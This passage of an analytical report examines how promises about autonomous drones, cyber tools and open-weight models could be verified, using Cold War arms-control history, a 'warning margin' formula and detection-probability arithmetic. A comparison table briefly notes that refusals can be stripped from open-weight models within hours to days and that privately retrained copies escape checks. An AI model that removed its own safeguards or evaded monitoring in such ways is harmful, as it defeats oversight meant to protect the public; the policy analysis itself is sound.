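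Unitree's robots have since appeared with weapons. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Chinese state television has shown one armed with a rifle in an exercise with Chinese troops, and that American marines attached a rocket launcher to another in September 2023. An armed version of a newer model appeared in a Chinese–Mongolian exercise in 2026, according to TechRadar.

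None of this proves that Unitree broke its promise, which covered only its own conduct. The company says it does not sell to China's military, and it is unclear how the army got the robots. When a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher turned up in Russia, the company told the South China Morning Post that it could not trace the machine and blamed resellers. A robot maker is in the same position here as the developer of an open-weight model.

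Sales records are a more direct test of the promise. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, searched Chinese procurement records and found at least eight universities that had bought Unitree products and held licences for classified defence work. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, one university customer gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase. Kharon doesn't establish whether Unitree knew this, but a careful review of customers should have raised questions.

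The other outside checks have come from a rival government. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked American agencies to investigate Unitree, and in June 2026 the Pentagon added the company to its list of Chinese military companies. These officials have access to intelligence, but their government is also trying to protect its own robot industry.

A better pledge would give somebody the right to check. Contracts could forbid buyers to attach weapons, require resellers to record each new owner, and let the maker withdraw service from anyone who breaks the rules. Unitree's product terms have users promise to take responsibility for their own actions, which shifts blame to the buyer but does not help anyone find out what the buyer did. An independent auditor could compare the serial numbers leaving the factory with sales records, then visit a random sample of customers.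 Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, too many for an auditor to visit every buyer, but the auditor could concentrate on resellers and laboratories with military contracts.

Update logs could show when a robot changes hands. A robot identifies itself when it contacts the maker's server, so an auditor might notice that a university's robot now connects from an army base. The army could avoid this by keeping the robot offline. The logs also wouldn't show that someone had attached a rifle with its own trigger, because that need not change the robot's software. They would be more useful for checking a promise about software, such as one not to supply a program that selects targets.

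Such logs create the same conflict as inspections between states, because they show the maker where its customers use their robots. American lawmakers already describe Unitree's machines as potential surveillance devices. The Chinese government may also prevent the company from proving its case. In March 2025 China restricted what people may publish about its armed forces. Austin Wang, a researcher at RAND, told Kharon that Unitree could not lawfully disclose how the army uses its robots, even if it knew.

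## Judging whether the checks are good enough

No combination of inspectors, logs and sensors removes all doubt, so a government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, who advised the Reagan administration on arms control. Mittelsteadt quotes him as saying that the United States should be able to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

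The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a dispute over how strict verification should be. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of catching militarily significant cheating in time to offset it. Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union broke rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring this was politically damaging. They wanted "effective verification" to catch minor violations too. In practice the two standards were much alike. Testifying in support of the INF Treaty in 1988, Nitze offered "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a meaningful force.

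### The warning margin

A government can test whether it would detect a violation in time with a simple subtraction:

warning margin = conversion time − (detection time + response time)

Detection time and conversion time both start with the first forbidden step. Response time starts when other states notice the violation and ends when they have offset it. If the margin is positive, the other states finish responding before the violator has a usable capability.

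Response time covers more than military preparations. Analysts have to interpret what the inspectors found, and political leaders have to decide whether it amounts to a violation. A state raises the matter with the other side, changes its own forces or leaves the treaty only after that decision.

Suppose inspectors visit an air base every 90 days and recognise any forbidden software they see, and other states need 30 days to respond. If the violation begins at a random time, the next visit comes 45 days later on average. A careful violator would start just after a visit and have the full 90 days before the next one.

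| Conversion time | Average margin | Margin if the violator starts just after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −70 days | −115 days |
| 30 days | −45 days | −90 days |
| 180 days | +105 days | +60 days |

A team of 200 technicians would need about five days to update 50,000 drones. Better inspectors would not help, because those in this example already miss nothing. Even if they detected the conversion instantly, the margin would be −25 days, because the response alone takes 25 days longer than the conversion.

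An agreement that also forbids development gives more warning only if someone can observe the development. Writing the targeting software could take six months, which could move drones into the last row if inspectors were able to detect that work. Inspectors who examine only the aircraft would see nothing until technicians began installing the software on day 175. Their next visit would fall on day 220 on average, so the margin would be 180 − (220 + 30) = −70 days, the same as for a finished program.

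### Detection rates and false alarms

Many weak inspections can look strong together. If each of twelve inspections has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

or 72 percent. This assumes that the violation is there to find on all twelve occasions. A party that converts its drones after the last visit runs no risk from any of them.

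Inspectors could come on random days, so that nobody knows which visit is the last. But with twelve random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within a particular five-day period is only 15 percent. If each visit has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of catching the conversion while it is under way falls below 2 percent. A later visit might still find the software, but too late to meet Nitze's standard.

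The chances of detection at each visit may not be independent either. Suppose half of all violators keep their software where inspectors are never allowed to look, while the other half face a 20 percent risk at each visit. The average risk per visit is still 10 percent, but twelve visits would expose only 47 percent of the violators, and no number of visits could expose more than half. Inspectors faced this problem with Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites.

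Inspectors can also accuse innocent parties. A screening method might cover 2,000 sites, five of which are breaking the agreement. If it flagged 80 percent of the violators and 1 percent of the other sites, it would produce four correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Only about one alarm in six would be real, and one violator would go undetected.

A second independent check of the same quality would clear almost all of the innocent sites, but it would also clear about one more violator, and the time it took would reduce the warning margin. If inspectors screened all 2,000 sites every day to shorten detection time, they would get about 20 false alarms a day, or more than 7,000 a year. A real violator could then plausibly dismiss an accusation as another false alarm.

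Checks that fail Nitze's standard can still be useful. Mittelsteadt gives verification a second goal, discouraging cheating by leaving a potential violator unsure whether it will be caught. A 47 percent risk of exposure might deter a government with much to lose, but probably not one that expects to win a war by using the forbidden weapon.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how likely it had to be that a violator would be caught. By 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

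The United States had already lowered its figure. It suggested 20 inspections in 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* mentions a reduction to 10 before the final seven. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says that officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many they needed.

The number of visits did matter. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and recognise every test site they visit, three visits have a 50 percent chance of exposing the programme and seven have an 81 percent chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances fall to 6 and 14 percent. These figures are invented, but better ones would not have settled the dispute, because whether 81 percent is enough depends on how much a government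 fears a secret test and how much it wants the treaty.

Daley therefore describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Both sides of the American debate had technical arguments. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban could assume conditions that made this easy, while supporters could stress how hard it would be and what would happen if others found out.

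Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for an alternative to a fixed number of inspections a year. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, plus ten in the Kurils alone, with no more than four of the 15 and three of the ten in any one year. The average would have been five a year, but the Americans could have carried out seven in a year when they were worried. The annual limits answered a Soviet objection that the Americans might use up all their inspections at once and then break the treaty.

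The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. *The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher, 2003) examined test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that prevailing American assumptions about verification had shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, criticises both the enthusiasts who reassured the public that satellites could read car number plates and the "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre ways to cheat.

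The standard can also drop sharply when relations improve. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their nuclear forces without detailed verification measures. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that merely recorded reductions both had already announced. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed treaties no matter how good the monitoring was, because they expected the US government to do nothing about the violations it found.

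When an agreement's wording is vague, judging compliance depends even more on politics. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes a clause in the SALT II Treaty of 1979 that let each side encrypt data from its missile tests unless this impeded verification. The clause gave no clear test for which encryption was allowed, and in 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating it. Drone makers also encrypt their software for innocent reasons, so an agreement would have to name the files that must stay readable.

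Daley recommends that rivals test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Experts would try to cheat under assumptions both sides had accepted, other teams would repeat the tests, and the results would include ranges of uncertainty. Scientists did similar work for two decades before the nuclear test ban of 1996, though Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. A joint trial with a few hundred drones could replace estimates of conversion time with measurements. Politicians would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but whatever they decide, a response that takes 30 days cannot stop a conversion that takes five.

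### The fear of a race to rearm

Nuclear strategists have long debated what happens when states give up a weapon but can quickly rebuild it. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the debate to an American government report of 1946. The report proposed spreading internationally run nuclear plants among the major powers, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could do the same and keep pace. The writer Jonathan Schell applied this principle, that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", when he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in 1984.

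Michael Mazarr described a less radical version, *virtual nuclear arsenals*, in a book he edited in 1997. States would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by removing warheads from missiles, and keep the parts. They could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, and the threat of doing so would still deter an attack.

The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that a world without finished nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than one with some. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he compares a state that could build a bomb to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He argues that what matters is how many weapons a government could have by a given date. At the start of a major war, each government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding their weapons. All would race to rebuild, and whoever finished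 first might attack the others' facilities or demand their surrender.

Mazarr replied that states were unlikely to plan to launch each weapon as soon as they had reassembled it. Ford finds this unconvincing unless the slower side's facilities could survive an attack. Otherwise, the faster side would have a strong incentive to strike while it was ahead.

Schelling's schedule applies to software almost unchanged. Whether an army has autonomous weapons today matters less than how many it could have by the end of the week. But adding autonomy through software lacks the bottleneck that slows nuclear rearmament. Baker notes that obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is harder than designing and assembling a bomb, and that both materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. An army that lawfully owns 50,000 suitable drones already has the part that is hard to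 obtain.

The race could also start more easily with software. Cold War strategists wanted crisis preparations to be either so discreet that they would not alarm the enemy, or so visible that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them. A drone update is discreet, but that also makes it hard for a rival to tell when no update has happened. In a crisis, the rival may assume that one has and convert its own drones.

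However, the pressure to strike first is probably weaker than it is with nuclear weapons, a few of which could destroy the plants an enemy needs to rearm. A few hundred autonomous drones could not destroy every copy of an enemy's targeting software, so the side that converted first would have only a short lead.

Mazarr's solution is hard to reconcile with a promise to abstain. If two armies could each convert their drones in five days, each could deter the other from converting by threatening to do the same. But both would need to store a tested targeting program, which a ban on building or preparing the capability forbids. They could keep such programs ready only if they had instead promised not to use autonomous weapons first.

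### The three cases compared

The conversion times in the table combine the estimates for each technology.

| | Drones | Cyber tools | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | About five days for 50,000 aircraft with finished software, weeks to months if engineers must write it | None for an existing tool, hours to weeks for a new one | Hours to days to remove refusals, one to six months to teach a complex skill |
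| Visible signs | Large trials, training, wreckage after attacks | Break-ins that the victim notices | Modified models that someone publishes, unusually large training jobs |
| Best check | An inspected chip that controls the weapon's release, and sealed records of attacks | Monitoring by the owners of targets that the parties have agreed to leave alone | Tests after deliberate further training, before release |
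| Main gap | Undeclared drones and stored software | Secret tools, and doubt about who broke in | Private copies that someone retrains on a few chips |

With a response time of 30 days, every conversion that takes days or hours has a negative margin. Slower conversions could have a positive margin, but only if outsiders notice the work early.

The cases differ more in how large a violation has to be before it matters. A hundred autonomous drones would change little in a war where each side flies tens of thousands of piloted ones, so inspections can be good enough even if they miss them. But a single copy of a dangerous model, or one intrusion into a power grid, can do serious harm, so few violations there would fall under Nitze's exception for insignificant ones. Daley says that detecting a forbidden training run provides "information, not a warning" if someone has already copied the model.

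### When the margin is negative

States can still reduce what a violator gains, or change the times in the formula.

A cap on armed drones reduces the size of the force that conversion could produce, but it does not slow conversion. With 5,000 aircraft instead of 50,000, the 200 technicians would finish in about half a day, and the resulting force would be a tenth of the size. A cap also makes hidden weapons matter more. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that states can correct a violation only if it is small compared with the forces both sides already have. Five hundred undeclared drones would add 1 percent to a fleet of 50,000 but 10 percent to a fleet of 5,000. Caps therefore work much better for large aircraft, which are hard to hide, than for small quadcopters, and they are useless for software and model weights.

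**Slowing updates.** If the drones had a sealed release chip that took two hours to replace, instead of software that takes ten minutes to update, the same 200 technicians would need about 62 days to convert 50,000 aircraft. If daily reports exposed the work after one day, the margin would be 62 − (1 + 30) = +31 days. This is one of the few ways to make the margin positive for drones that already carry a suitable computer. But 2,000 technicians could finish in just over six days, and if 10,000 autonomous drones were already a serious threat, 200 technicians could convert that number in less than two weeks. The chip also slows the conversion of declared drones only, and no similar delay can be added to an open model after its release.

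**Defence.** Nitze's aim was to deny the violator any benefit, and a defence already in place can do this even without warning of a violation. Interceptors that work against autonomous drones also work against piloted ones, so an army can justify buying them even if its rival keeps the promise. For cyber tools, defence is probably the best of the four options, because repairing a flaw protects against every attacker, including those outside the agreement. However, an intruder may need only one of the many flaws that a network's owner has to repair.

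**Accountability for use.** Sealed records and investigations of wreckage work no matter how quickly drones can be converted, but they deter only governments that expect consequences. States could agree on some consequences in advance. Schelling suggested that if nuclear disarmament collapsed, rivals might agree to rearm together up to small arsenals, under the inspections they had already accepted. Similarly, a drone agreement could provide that if one side converts its fleet, the others may convert up to a fixed number of their own drones, and everyone must keep recording attacks. This would preserve some limits after the ban failed, but only if the state that broke the ban complied with these terms.
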